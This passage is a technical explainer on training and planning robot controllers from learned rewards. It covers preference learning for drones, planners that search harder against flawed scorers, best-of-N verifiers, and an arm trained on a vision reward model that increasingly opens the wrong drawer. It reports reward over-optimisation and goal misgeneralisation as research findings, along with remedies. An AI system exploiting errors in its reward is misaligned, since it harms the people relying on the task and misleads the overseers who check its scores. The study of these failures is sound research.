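A good starting policy reduces the practice needed. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first trained a policy to copy demonstrations, then used preferences to improve it. In simulated control tasks, this gave lower regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) than copying or preference learning alone. Their theoretical upper bound on regret also falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

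### Learning the reward and the policy together

The loop above takes the reward as given. Adversarial imitation learns it during training, from demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives its objective as maximising

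average of log D(s, a) over demonstrations + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the policy's actions

The policy receives reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how training alternates between updating the policy against the current discriminator and retraining the discriminator on the policy's new behaviour.

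Suppose the operator passes people on the right 60% of the time and the policy does so 20%. The best possible discriminator gives this action D = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the policy gets a high reward for it and chooses it more often. When the policy also reaches 60%, D falls to 0.5. If the rest of its behaviour matches too, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action gets the same reward.

The discriminator left at the end of training is therefore a poor reward to keep. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) states that such a discriminator cannot train a new policy from scratch. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed an adversarial method to recover a reusable reward, and used its rewards to train policies in environments that differed considerably from the original one. *Learning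 Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) tests reusability by changing the simulator's physical parameters, discarding the old policy and training a new one on the recovered reward.

The discriminator can also learn too early to separate the demonstrations from the policy's actions perfectly. Nearly everything the policy does then gets the same low score, so the reward doesn't show which attempts were better. *PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots, found that randomness in the policy's actions prevents this overfitting, but that too much randomness makes the reward less informative. *ADP* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, stabilises its discriminator by penalising steep changes in its score around the reference motions.

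### Training directly on preferences

With preference data, engineers can leave out the reward network altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective and rearranges it to express the reward through the policy:

reward(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β · log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two actions in that state. The predicted preference then depends only on the trained policy and the reference policy. Training adjusts the trained policy until these predictions fit the human choices. The reward remains in the mathematics as the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an action.

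The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two actions' log-ratios, so training can lower both. Suppose that, with β = 1, the log-ratio of the preferred action falls to −100 and that of the rejected one to −103. The model then assigns 95% probability to the human's choice, even though the policy has almost stopped producing either action.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *FlowPRO*, on a real two-armed robot. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motions. When the robot was about to fail, an operator rewound it to just before the mistake, restored the scene and demonstrated a correction, which gave a matched pair of one bad and one good attempt. They compared several ways of training on these data, with one round of training on a single task, packing cosmetics.

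| Training | Success, familiar object positions | Success, new object positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation of good actions | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation of good actions alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and an anchor to the reference | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, anchor and imitation | 94% | 91% |

The anchor is an extra term that pulls the log-ratios of both actions towards zero. With DPO alone, the preferred actions' implied reward fell to around −100, although it stayed above that of the rejected ones. Adding DPO to imitation without the anchor made the robot slightly worse than imitation alone. The bad attempts helped only with the anchor, and they helped most when the objects were in positions the original training had not covered.

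### Learning acrobatic flight from preferences

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly continuous powerloops, which are vertical circles. For comparison, they wrote a shaped reward by hand. It gave credit for speed along a target circle and subtracted penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

With no copied policy to start from, the drone first explored in simulation, rewarded for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.25-second clips, and five small neural networks learned rewards from the comparisons. PPO trained the policy on the networks' combined output. The team cycled through collecting comparisons, retraining the reward networks and improving the policy, for a total of 30 million simulated steps.

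The five networks, called an ensemble, start from different random weights and disagree most where the labels say little. Merk and colleagues used that disagreement in the preference model itself. For each clip they added up the average predicted reward, μ, and combined the spread between networks at each step into one standard deviation, σ. The predicted preference is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

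where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. If clip 1 leads by one point and the combined spread is 0.5, the predicted preference is 98%. With a spread of 2, the same lead gives only 69%. An ambiguous label therefore doesn't force the networks into a confident answer. Before each retraining, the team also reset the network that had predicted the newest labels worst, which kept the ensemble varied.

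The main comparison used 1,000 synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher shaped reward. The full method scored 382, or 88.4% of the 432 that PPO scored when it trained directly on the shaped reward. The standard method, Preference PPO, scored 239, or 55.2%. These percentages measure how well each method recovered a known formula from comparisons, not how much people liked the flying. Each method's score is an average of only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 81 for the full method and 158 for the standard one.

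For a separate run, a person labelled 1,000 pairs, and labelling and training together took under five hours. Leaving out ties, the shaped reward agreed with this person on 60.7% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The annotator had also written the shaped reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that the shaped reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. Part of the disagreement may instead have arisen because the annotator couldn't see rotation rates or energy use, which the shaped reward's penalties partly reflect. Some pairs were also included because the reward networks disagreed about them, so they may have been hard to judge. Nobody measured how often the annotator would have agreed with a second person, or with their own earlier answers.

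The team then transferred the policies to a real 220-gram drone without further training. All of them flew powerloops, including the one from the standard method, so the real flights confirm that the training carries over from simulation but do not show which method is better. Another policy, trained with the same settings and using only human preferences, flew a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward.

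### Why reward disagreement?

During training, Merk and colleagues added a random bonus to the average predicted reward, and the bonus was larger where the five networks disagreed more. The bonus encourages the policy to go where the predicted reward is least reliable, which is useful because the annotator can only label what the drone has tried.

Three reward networks might rate a new manoeuvre at 3, 0 and 0, and a familiar one at 1.5 each. The familiar manoeuvre has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Adding one standard deviation as a bonus raises the new one to 2.4, so the policy tries it. A person then compares the resulting clips, and the next retraining lowers the 3 if the manoeuvre is bad or raises the zeros if it is good. Either way, the networks agree more closely and the bonus shrinks.

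Without new labels to correct the score of 3, the policy trains towards a value that may be wrong. For fixed data, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, instead of adding a bonus. The new manoeuvre then scores −0.4, and the familiar one stays at 1.5. The policy may miss a good manoeuvre, but it stays with behaviour that the data support.

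The bonus comes from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022). They reduced its weight steadily during training and expected the disagreement itself to vanish as labels accumulated. In *UBP2*, by Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a planner controlled a simulated robot arm and sought out uncertain rewards, dynamics and long-term values, but only until the label budget ran out. A trained policy then took over. Across ten tasks with simulated labels, success averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 63% for a version that ignored uncertainty.

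The evidence from the drone is less clear. Improving the preference model raised the score from 239 to 281, adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and resetting the worst network then raised it to 382. On a simulated walking task, the bonus helped without any resetting. Perhaps the drone's ensemble needed the resets before its disagreement became informative, but each version had only three runs and the scores varied widely, so chance could also explain the drop. Merk and colleagues also trained their networks to keep an average spread of 0.05, so some of the bonus remains however many labels they collect.

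### What the finished policy keeps

The drone's policy is a network with about 20,000 adjustable numbers. Fifty times a second, it turns the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates and previous command into a new command, which sets the thrust and three rotation rates. The five reward networks aren't used in this computation. Their scores influenced which actions became more likely during training, and the policy keeps those changes, including any caused by mistakes in the reward.

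In an ideal case, some of the reward can be recovered from the trained policy's action probabilities. The corridor robot trained at β = 1 passes on the left with probability 0.67 and waits with probability 0.09. With a uniform reference, the logarithm of their ratio is 2, which equals the gap between the two scores. This calculation uses DPO's formula in reverse. It requires knowing the reference policy and β, and training must have reached the true optimum in that state. In a task with many steps, the result also mixes the action's reward with everything that followed it in the simulator.

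A learned reward can therefore remain useful after a change that makes a trained policy outdated. If the corridor robot gets new wheels that turn more slowly, a reward for keeping a metre away from people still describes the desired behaviour. A planner with an updated dynamics model can use that reward to start the turn earlier, and engineers can use it to train a new policy. The old policy still produces turning commands that suited the old wheels.

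**Speed.** *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) measured a policy's computing time at about 0.3 milliseconds on the onboard computer of a drone with tilting rotors. On the same computer, model predictive control usually finished within its 10-millisecond limit but sometimes exceeded it. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) measured 0.3 milliseconds for a policy and 15 to 578 milliseconds for various planners in a simple navigation task on a laptop.

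Policies can also run on very small computers. The drone controllers in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) take up at most 7.5 kilobytes of a microcontroller's program memory. A planner on limited hardware may have to search less thoroughly. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025), a sampling planner performed worse when limited to 2,048 samples on the drone's computer. But the difference in computing time depends on the software. *CA-AC-MPC* (2026) reduced a short-horizon planner's time to 1.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.25 milliseconds for a policy. None of these controllers used a reward learned from people, and a large learned scorer would slow the planners but not the trained policies.

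**Changing the reward.** A policy normally needs retraining when its priorities change, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that new weights also need validation before release. Torne and colleagues avoid some of this retraining by making the priorities an input to the policy. Their annotators name qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and compare attempts on them, and a reward model learns to score each quality separately. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores as extra inputs. In use, an operator requests high scores for the qualities that matter.

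In one simulated task, the same policy could place a nut quickly on either the right or the left peg, depending on the scores requested. It placed nuts on the right peg faster than any demonstration had, by combining the speed of the left-peg demonstrations with the right-peg target. But the policy only accepts scores for qualities chosen before training, and someone has to pick target scores high enough to be useful without going beyond what the training covered.

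An engineer can inspect a planner's decision through its log, which can list the candidate trajectories and their scores. The scores might show that the car chose a riskier trajectory because its progress outweighed a small predicted chance of collision. A policy's log contains the observation and the action. If the engineers kept the reward network, they can use it afterwards to score that action and compare it with alternatives. This shows whether the action scores higher under the learned reward, but not why the policy chose it.

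**States that were rare in training.** A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained policies to guide a simulated mouse to cheese in a maze. The reward was always for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner. When fewer than about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, policies learned to head for the corner and ignore the cheese. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, and about 1% in a third task.

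Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a policy that fails in only one maze out of a hundred loses at most 1% of the reward it could get. Training may stop improving the policy before it corrects such a small loss. The mazes were simple grid worlds, not robot tasks, but their reward contained no error, so a faulty reward cannot explain the failure. A planner with the same reward and an accurate map would score the route to the cheese correctly in any maze, however rare, if its search found that route.

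Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by training more often on mazes where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible result. This was enough for the policies to learn the right goal even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. If no original mazes did, replaying difficult ones couldn't help, but a maze-editing program that could move the cheese could still create such mazes.

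## What happens when a planner searches harder against a learned reward?

In the corridor example, a single wrong score made the robot's choices worse as it searched harder. A real learned reward has many errors of different sizes, and a planner may or may not encounter the harmful ones. Bakshi and Bose measured the effect in simulation by varying the search strength and the reward while keeping the rest of the planner the same.

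At every step, a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour supplied a plan for the next 20 steps. The planner, MPPI, then made 256 noisy copies of that plan and averaged them, giving more weight to copies with higher scores. The experiment compared gentle search (λ = 3) with hard search (λ = 0.01), in which the average comes almost entirely from the copy with the highest score.

The learned rewards were small neural networks fitted to comparisons between pairs of clips. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each of the simulated walkers described earlier, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the other tasks, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For these tasks, a program designed to make random errors did most of the comparisons, and the two researchers also judged several hundred pairs.

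Bakshi and Bose again used each benchmark's hand-written reward as the true objective. They also used it as a "perfect scorer" to measure how much of any loss comes from the search itself. In the main experiments, the planner used the exact simulator, so errors in a dynamics model can't explain the results.

### Harder search on five tasks

The table gives the average true return, which is the total of the hand-written reward over an episode.

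| Task and labels | Copied policy, no planner | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

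On HalfCheetah, harder search against the learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262, but with the perfect scorer it raised the true return from 884 to 980. The Hopper result is less informative because harder search hurt performance there even with the perfect scorer.

The drawer with human labels was the most extreme case. With gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With harder search (λ = 0.1 and below), it opened it in none of 20, although the copied policy did so in 10 of 10. In a recorded episode, the arm made the pulling movement about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. With synthetic labels, the planner moved the hand into a corner that the training data did not cover and that the scorer rated highly.

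Search helped on the window task, raising the true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, depending on the number of labels. More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task, where the return was 948 with 2,000 synthetic labels. But on the plate task, the return still fell from 977 to 319 as the search became harder, even with 2,000 labels.

A stronger optimiser did not help either. The cross-entropy method performed best of the planners tested when given the perfect scorer, but with a learned reward on the plate task it scored 68 and never succeeded.

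### Why a good accuracy score gives no warning

Developers usually check a learned reward on comparison pairs held out from training. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of these pairs correctly. But when Bakshi and Bose tested it on the planner's own proposals, the correlation between its scores and the true values was only 0.07, barely better than random.

The two numbers can both be correct because they come from different kinds of comparison. The noise added to the arm's motion in the labelled clips ranged from none to a lot, so in many pairs one clip was clearly better. The proposals all start from the same state and are noisy copies of the same plan, so the differences between them can be much smaller.

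Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of one point, and that errors and true values are independent and normally distributed. If the true values of the labelled clips have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the scorer orders about 88% of pairs correctly. If the true values of the proposals have a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, the same errors are much larger than the differences between proposals. The scorer then orders 52% of pairs correctly, and the correlation between its scores and the true values is 0.07.

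The human labels for the drawer task show how much close comparisons matter. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person decided, and the scorer trained on them had the best held-out accuracy of all, at 97%. But the person answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 answers with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order but left out those 55 pairs, it never did. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead gave 6 of 10 again, so the failures came from losing the pairs that looked equally good to a person rather than from having fewer labels.

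Held-out checks can also underrate a learned reward. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward at each step was only 0.08 on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The correlation on the proposals predicted the initial effect of searching harder to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings.

Besides this correlation, the result of a search depends on how much adding noise to a good plan lowers its true value, because choosing among the noisy copies has to make up for that loss. In most settings, the noise lowered true value by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with the learned scorers recovered only part of that. On the window task, the noise lowered it by 0.33 standard deviations and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, which explains why search helped there.

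Monitoring the predicted score during operation isn't a reliable way to detect a drop in true return. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's total for the executed episode rose while the true return fell. On the plate task, and with human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose think that in these cases the planner kept choosing plans that looked good when chosen but no longer did when it replanned a moment later.

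In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 robot scorers and argue that agreement on a fixed set of recordings overstates a scorer's value once a robot optimises against it. They found no shared benchmark that measures how easily optimisation can exploit each scorer.

### How much gain can a planner guarantee?

Bakshi and Bose also derived how strongly a planner should search when the size of its scorer's errors is known. Suppose proposal i has the learned score Ĵᵢ and the true value Jᵢ, so the error is eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. The planner gives it a weight wᵢ, and the weights average 1. Without search, every weight is 1. If the planner picks the single best of 256 proposals, that one has a weight of 256 and all the others have 0. Compared with no search,

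predicted gain = average of (wᵢ − 1) · Ĵᵢ

true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1) · Jᵢ

Subtracting the true gain from the predicted gain leaves the average of (wᵢ − 1) · eᵢ. An error that is the same for every proposal cancels out, because wᵢ − 1 averages zero, so only the spread of the errors matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

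predicted gain − true gain ≤ σ · s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, and s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². It measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights, and its square is the χ² divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. It follows that

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ · s

If only σ is known about the errors, no better guarantee is possible. In the worst case, the scorer overrates each plan in exact proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it.

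As an example, a planner has 256 proposals whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread σ is 0.5. If the planner averages over the best k proposals with equal weights, s is √(256/k − 1).

| Proposals averaged | Predicted gain | Distance moved, s | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| Top 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | +0.40 |
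| Top 16 | 1.97 | 3.87 | +0.03 |
| Top 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

The proposal with the highest predicted gain could have a true value 5.2 units below that of the average proposal. Averaging over the top 64 guarantees an improvement of 0.4. Taking more samples worsens the guarantee for a single pick. With 1,024 proposals, the best score rises only to about 3.2 while s doubles to 32, so the top pick could be about 12.8 units worse than the average proposal.

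Equal weights on the top k are easy to calculate but not quite optimal. The optimal rule gives no weight to proposals that score below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far they score above it. It sets the temperature so that λ · s = σ, which the planner can check from its own weights. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, the best guarantee is zero and the planner shouldn't search.

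The error spread also has a direct link to the correlation ρ between learned scores and true values:

σ = (spread of the scores) · √(1 − ρ²)

An error spread (σ) of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. The drawer scorer's correlation is 0.07, which gives a σ of 0.998, so the guaranteed gain is close to zero however the planner sets its weights.

These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually less harmful. Bakshi and Bose tested the optimal rule at 2,042 states, using the true error spread. The rule never lost value, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations of true value. Ordinary hard search had a higher average gain in 10 of the 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that replans hundreds of times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

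The guarantee covers only the choice among proposals over the 20 steps that the planner looks ahead. On the plate task, these choices still improved the plans on average, and the loss came from what happened after those 20 steps.

### Picking the best of several candidates

Many robot arms now use a simpler form of search called best-of-N selection. A vision-language-action model's output is partly random, so running it N times gives N candidate motions. A scorer, which this field calls a verifier, rates them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. This corresponds to MPPI at a temperature of zero, with search strength depending on N.

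In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) first tested a perfect verifier, which always chose the candidate action closest to the recorded expert's. The error kept falling as the number of candidates grew, and was 59% lower with 10,000 candidates. A robot has no such verifier, so they trained a verifier on 20 million synthetic comparisons. On a real arm, the trained verifier raised average success on four unfamiliar tasks from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials per method. With an earlier verifier, the same policy averaged only 30%, slightly worse than with no verifier.

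A verifier may also need training data that emphasizes the moments when its choice matters. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to states where the policy's candidates differ strongly, such as just before a grasp. While an arm moves through free space, the candidates are nearly the same, so the verifier learns little about choosing between them. Across two simulated benchmarks and a real arm, the verifier improved success by up to 13.6% over executing a single sample.

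A larger N can also make results worse. In *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026) tested this on a simulated arm that grasps a moving bottle. A randomly chosen candidate succeeded 47.5% of the time. They trained two verifiers on the same set of about 280 labelled grasps. One used decision trees and reached 59.6% with all the candidates available. The other, a neural network, did best with two candidates and then fell to 43.7%, below random choice. Both verifiers had the same training data, so the amount of data alone doesn't determine when search becomes harmful.

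Hong and colleagues improved both verifiers with extra, unlabelled recordings of grasps. It is much easier to see whether the bottle is in the gripper after a grasp than to predict it beforehand, so they trained a program to judge short clips of the outcome, used it to score the recordings, and trained the verifiers on those scores. With all candidates available, the neural verifier then reached 60.9% and the tree verifier 69.0%. For comparison, trying each of 16 candidates twice and choosing the best gave 85.4%.

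Bakshi and Bose found a similar decline on their tasks. When a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs chose among 16 noisy actions, the score on the drawer task was 530, compared with 755 for a single noisy action without selection. With 2,000 training pairs, selection helped for every number of actions they tried.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N selection for language models can work well at a suitable N but over-optimises an imperfect reward when N is large. They proposed drawing one candidate at random under a χ² penalty, so that results stop getting worse as N grows. When Bakshi and Bose drew one plan this way for HalfCheetah and the drawer, it did worse than MPPI's average, which cancels some of the noise in the individual plans.

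Averaging can help vision-language-action models too. *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) compared executing the top candidate with executing a weighted average, using the same verifier and eight candidates. On long simulated tasks with a partly trained policy, the top candidate succeeded 34.4% of the time and the weighted average 44.2%. The weights were equivalent to averaging about two candidates, which gives a distance s of about 1.7, compared with 2.6 for picking one of eight. With a better-trained policy, the success rates were closer, at 77.0% for the top candidate and 78.2% for the average.

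The benefit of search also depends on how good the policy is. In the same study, averaging 16 candidates raised the partly trained policy's success across 40 tasks from 54.1% to 80.9%. But for the most thoroughly trained policy, averaging eight candidates lowered success on the long tasks by 11 percentage points. When Hiratsuka and colleagues added disturbances absent from this policy's training, averaging again raised success, by 6.6 points. When a policy's actions are already good, a verifier can improve them only slightly, so its mistakes matter more.

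### Searching against a driving scorer

DrivoR, the driving planner described earlier, generates 64 trajectories and executes the one with the highest score. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, used its scorer to look for trajectories that score higher than any of the 64. Their method, TOAD, applies the cross-entropy method to the car's acceleration and turning rate at each step:

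1. Start from the trajectory that the planner chose.
2. Sample 64 variations, with a spread based on how much the planner's own proposals differ.
3. Score each variation, and subtract penalties for discomfort and for distance from the original trajectory.
4. Keep the best eight and sample around them, for five rounds in total.
5. Execute the result only if it scores higher than the original, apart from the distance penalty.

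The scorer has already processed the camera images, so the whole search adds about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

Xu and colleagues also ran the search with two scorers trained on fixed lists of trajectories. The table shows the results in EPDMS, the extended score of the NAVSIM driving benchmark. DrivoR alone scores 54.6.

| Scorer | Re-ranking DrivoR's 64 proposals | Searching for new trajectories | Searching with safeguards |
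|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 54.6 | 56.3 | |
| GTRS-A, fixed list | 38.2 | 24.7 | 54.2 |
| SparseDriveV2, fixed list | 39.0 | 40.1 | 54.8 |

With DrivoR's own scorer, the search raised the driving score by 1.7 points. With the GTRS-A scorer, the score fell by more than half. A large part of that drop came before any search, because GTRS-A ranked DrivoR's unfamiliar proposals poorly, and the search then made the result much worse.

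A third planner, Hydra-MDP, helps separate the two problems because it chooses from the same list of trajectories that GTRS-A trained on. Hydra-MDP scored 40.9 on its own and 40.3 when GTRS-A re-ranked its candidates. The score fell to 38.1 when the search included trajectories outside the list. With DrivoR's scorer, the search raised the score to 49.7.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DrivoR's scorer works because it was trained on freely generated trajectories, while a fixed-list scorer is trained only on the trajectories in its list. This is plausible, but the scorers also differ in other ways, and nobody has retrained one of them changing only the training trajectories.

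Even with the successful scorer, the driving score of iPad, one of the weaker planners, peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Across three planners, TOAD's trajectory was worse than the planner's original in 21% to 35% of NAVSIM's harder test scenes, and much worse in 5% to 17%. The average score still improved, most for the weaker planners, with iPad's rising from 34.7 to 49.8.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean driving that people prefer, as with other scorers trained on this benchmark's marks. Xu and colleagues also tested DrivoR with TOAD in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. The driving score rose in scenes from three of four data sets, in one case from 39.7 to 49.9, and fell from 44.2 to 42.8 in the fourth. In three of the four data sets, the car completed less of its route. The researchers did not test TOAD on a real car, and they chose its settings on scenes that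 overlap with the main test, which the benchmark's developers had approved.

Training data is probably part of the reason search helped DrivoR but hurt the simulated arm. DrivoR's scorer learned from simulator scores for dozens of generated trajectories in each training scene, while the arm's scorer learned from a few hundred comparisons. TOAD also limits how far the search can go.

### Remedies, and where they fail

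A planner can perform worse when its search moves too far from the original proposals. When Xu and colleagues removed TOAD's penalty for moving away from the original trajectory, DrivoR lost 4.5 points on the validation scenes. When Hiratsuka and colleagues made their candidates more varied by raising the noise multiplier from 1.2 to 3.0, the success rate on long tasks fell from 42% to 6%.

But a short distance is only useful if the scorer ranks nearby plans correctly. Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against the distance moved and found that the best distance varied by task. On the walkers, return rose and then fell, so moderate search was best. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, return fell from the start, and on the window task it kept rising.

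TOAD uses similar safeguards. It stops the search early when the scorer's confidence in its best candidates drops below 80% of its starting value, and it accepts a new trajectory only if the original planner's scorer also scores it higher. With the GTRS-A scorer, these safeguards raised the driving score from 24.7 to 54.2. DrivoR reaches 54.6 with no search, so the safeguards prevented nearly all the damage from searching with a weak scorer, but the search still brought no improvement.

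**Cautious ensembles.** A planner can take the average score from several networks and subtract one standard deviation, much like the disagreement penalty described earlier for training policies on fixed data. The table shows how this method and the calibration method described below performed under hard search in Bakshi and Bose's experiments.

| True return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
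|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no remedy | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble of five | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With synthetic labels, the ensemble fixed the drawer task, and the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With human labels, the planner opened it in only 1 of 10 runs, and on the plate task the ensemble didn't help at all. Scorers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. In some settings, the true spread of errors was up to 2.8 times as large as the spread estimated from their disagreement.

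**Calibration on the planner's proposals.** Bakshi and Bose estimated the error spread from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. They ranked each pair by its true return and counted the share c that the scorer ordered the same way. For normally distributed values, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π · (c − ½))

If the scorer gets 80 of the 100 pairs right, ρ is 0.81 and σ is 0.59 times the spread of the scores, so the planner can do some search. If it gets 60 right, ρ is 0.31 and σ is 0.95 times the spread, so the planner barely searches, and at 50 or below it doesn't search at all.

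This was the safest remedy tested. The drawer and plate tasks succeeded in every run, and with human labels the planner correctly did not search. Because it was cautious, it missed some of the possible gain on the window task. An automatic temperature rule that needs no ranked pairs did better on HalfCheetah, scoring 521, but never opened the drawer with human labels.

Calibration limited the damage from a poor reward, but the table shows that the calibrated planner beat the copied policy only on Hopper. In the other four columns, the copied policy did better on average without a planner, although the HalfCheetah results varied too much between runs to be sure.

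In deployment, a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the pairs, the calibrated planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. The scorer and its labeller can share a bias, so calibration needs rankings from someone else. Both researchers also answered "can't tell" for about 70% of the pairs. The remaining pairs were easier, which made the scorer seem more accurate than it was. Correcting for these ties raised the planner's success with the labeller's rankings to 10 out of 10.

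The most effective change was to label trajectories from the planner's own search. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 labelled pairs, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 labels on clips from the resulting episodes. Hard search then reached 834 instead of 504. Combined with a cautious ensemble, it reached 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This was better than the copied policy's 898 and about as good as using 2,000 labels from the original data.

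The evidence for this comes from one simulated task with synthetic labels, where 2 of the 10 runs without the ensemble still failed. The other results are similarly limited because the scorers were small networks, two people supplied all the human labels for the arm, and most averages come from 10 runs. With this method, the planner must also make mistakes before anyone can label them, so a robot that works near people would have to make them in simulation or under close supervision.

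## What happens when a policy is trained harder against a learned reward?

Training makes a policy repeat whatever earns a high score, including mistakes that the learned reward overrates. To catch this, developers usually check that the reward gives successful attempts higher scores than failed ones, and that the policy succeeds more often as training goes on. In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm passed both checks while it opened the wrong drawer more and more often.

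### An arm that opens the wrong drawer

The simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at its task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The robot arm started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. This kind of policy is a network that refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of motions. Over 5,040 attempts at the task, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then adjusted the policy's 252 million parameters to raise its score from a reward model called Robometer. Robometer takes eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. In comparison runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the drawer had opened.

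The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe (rewards progress at each step) | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
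| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs trained on the Robometer reward. The runs trained on true task completion used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference comes from the reward.

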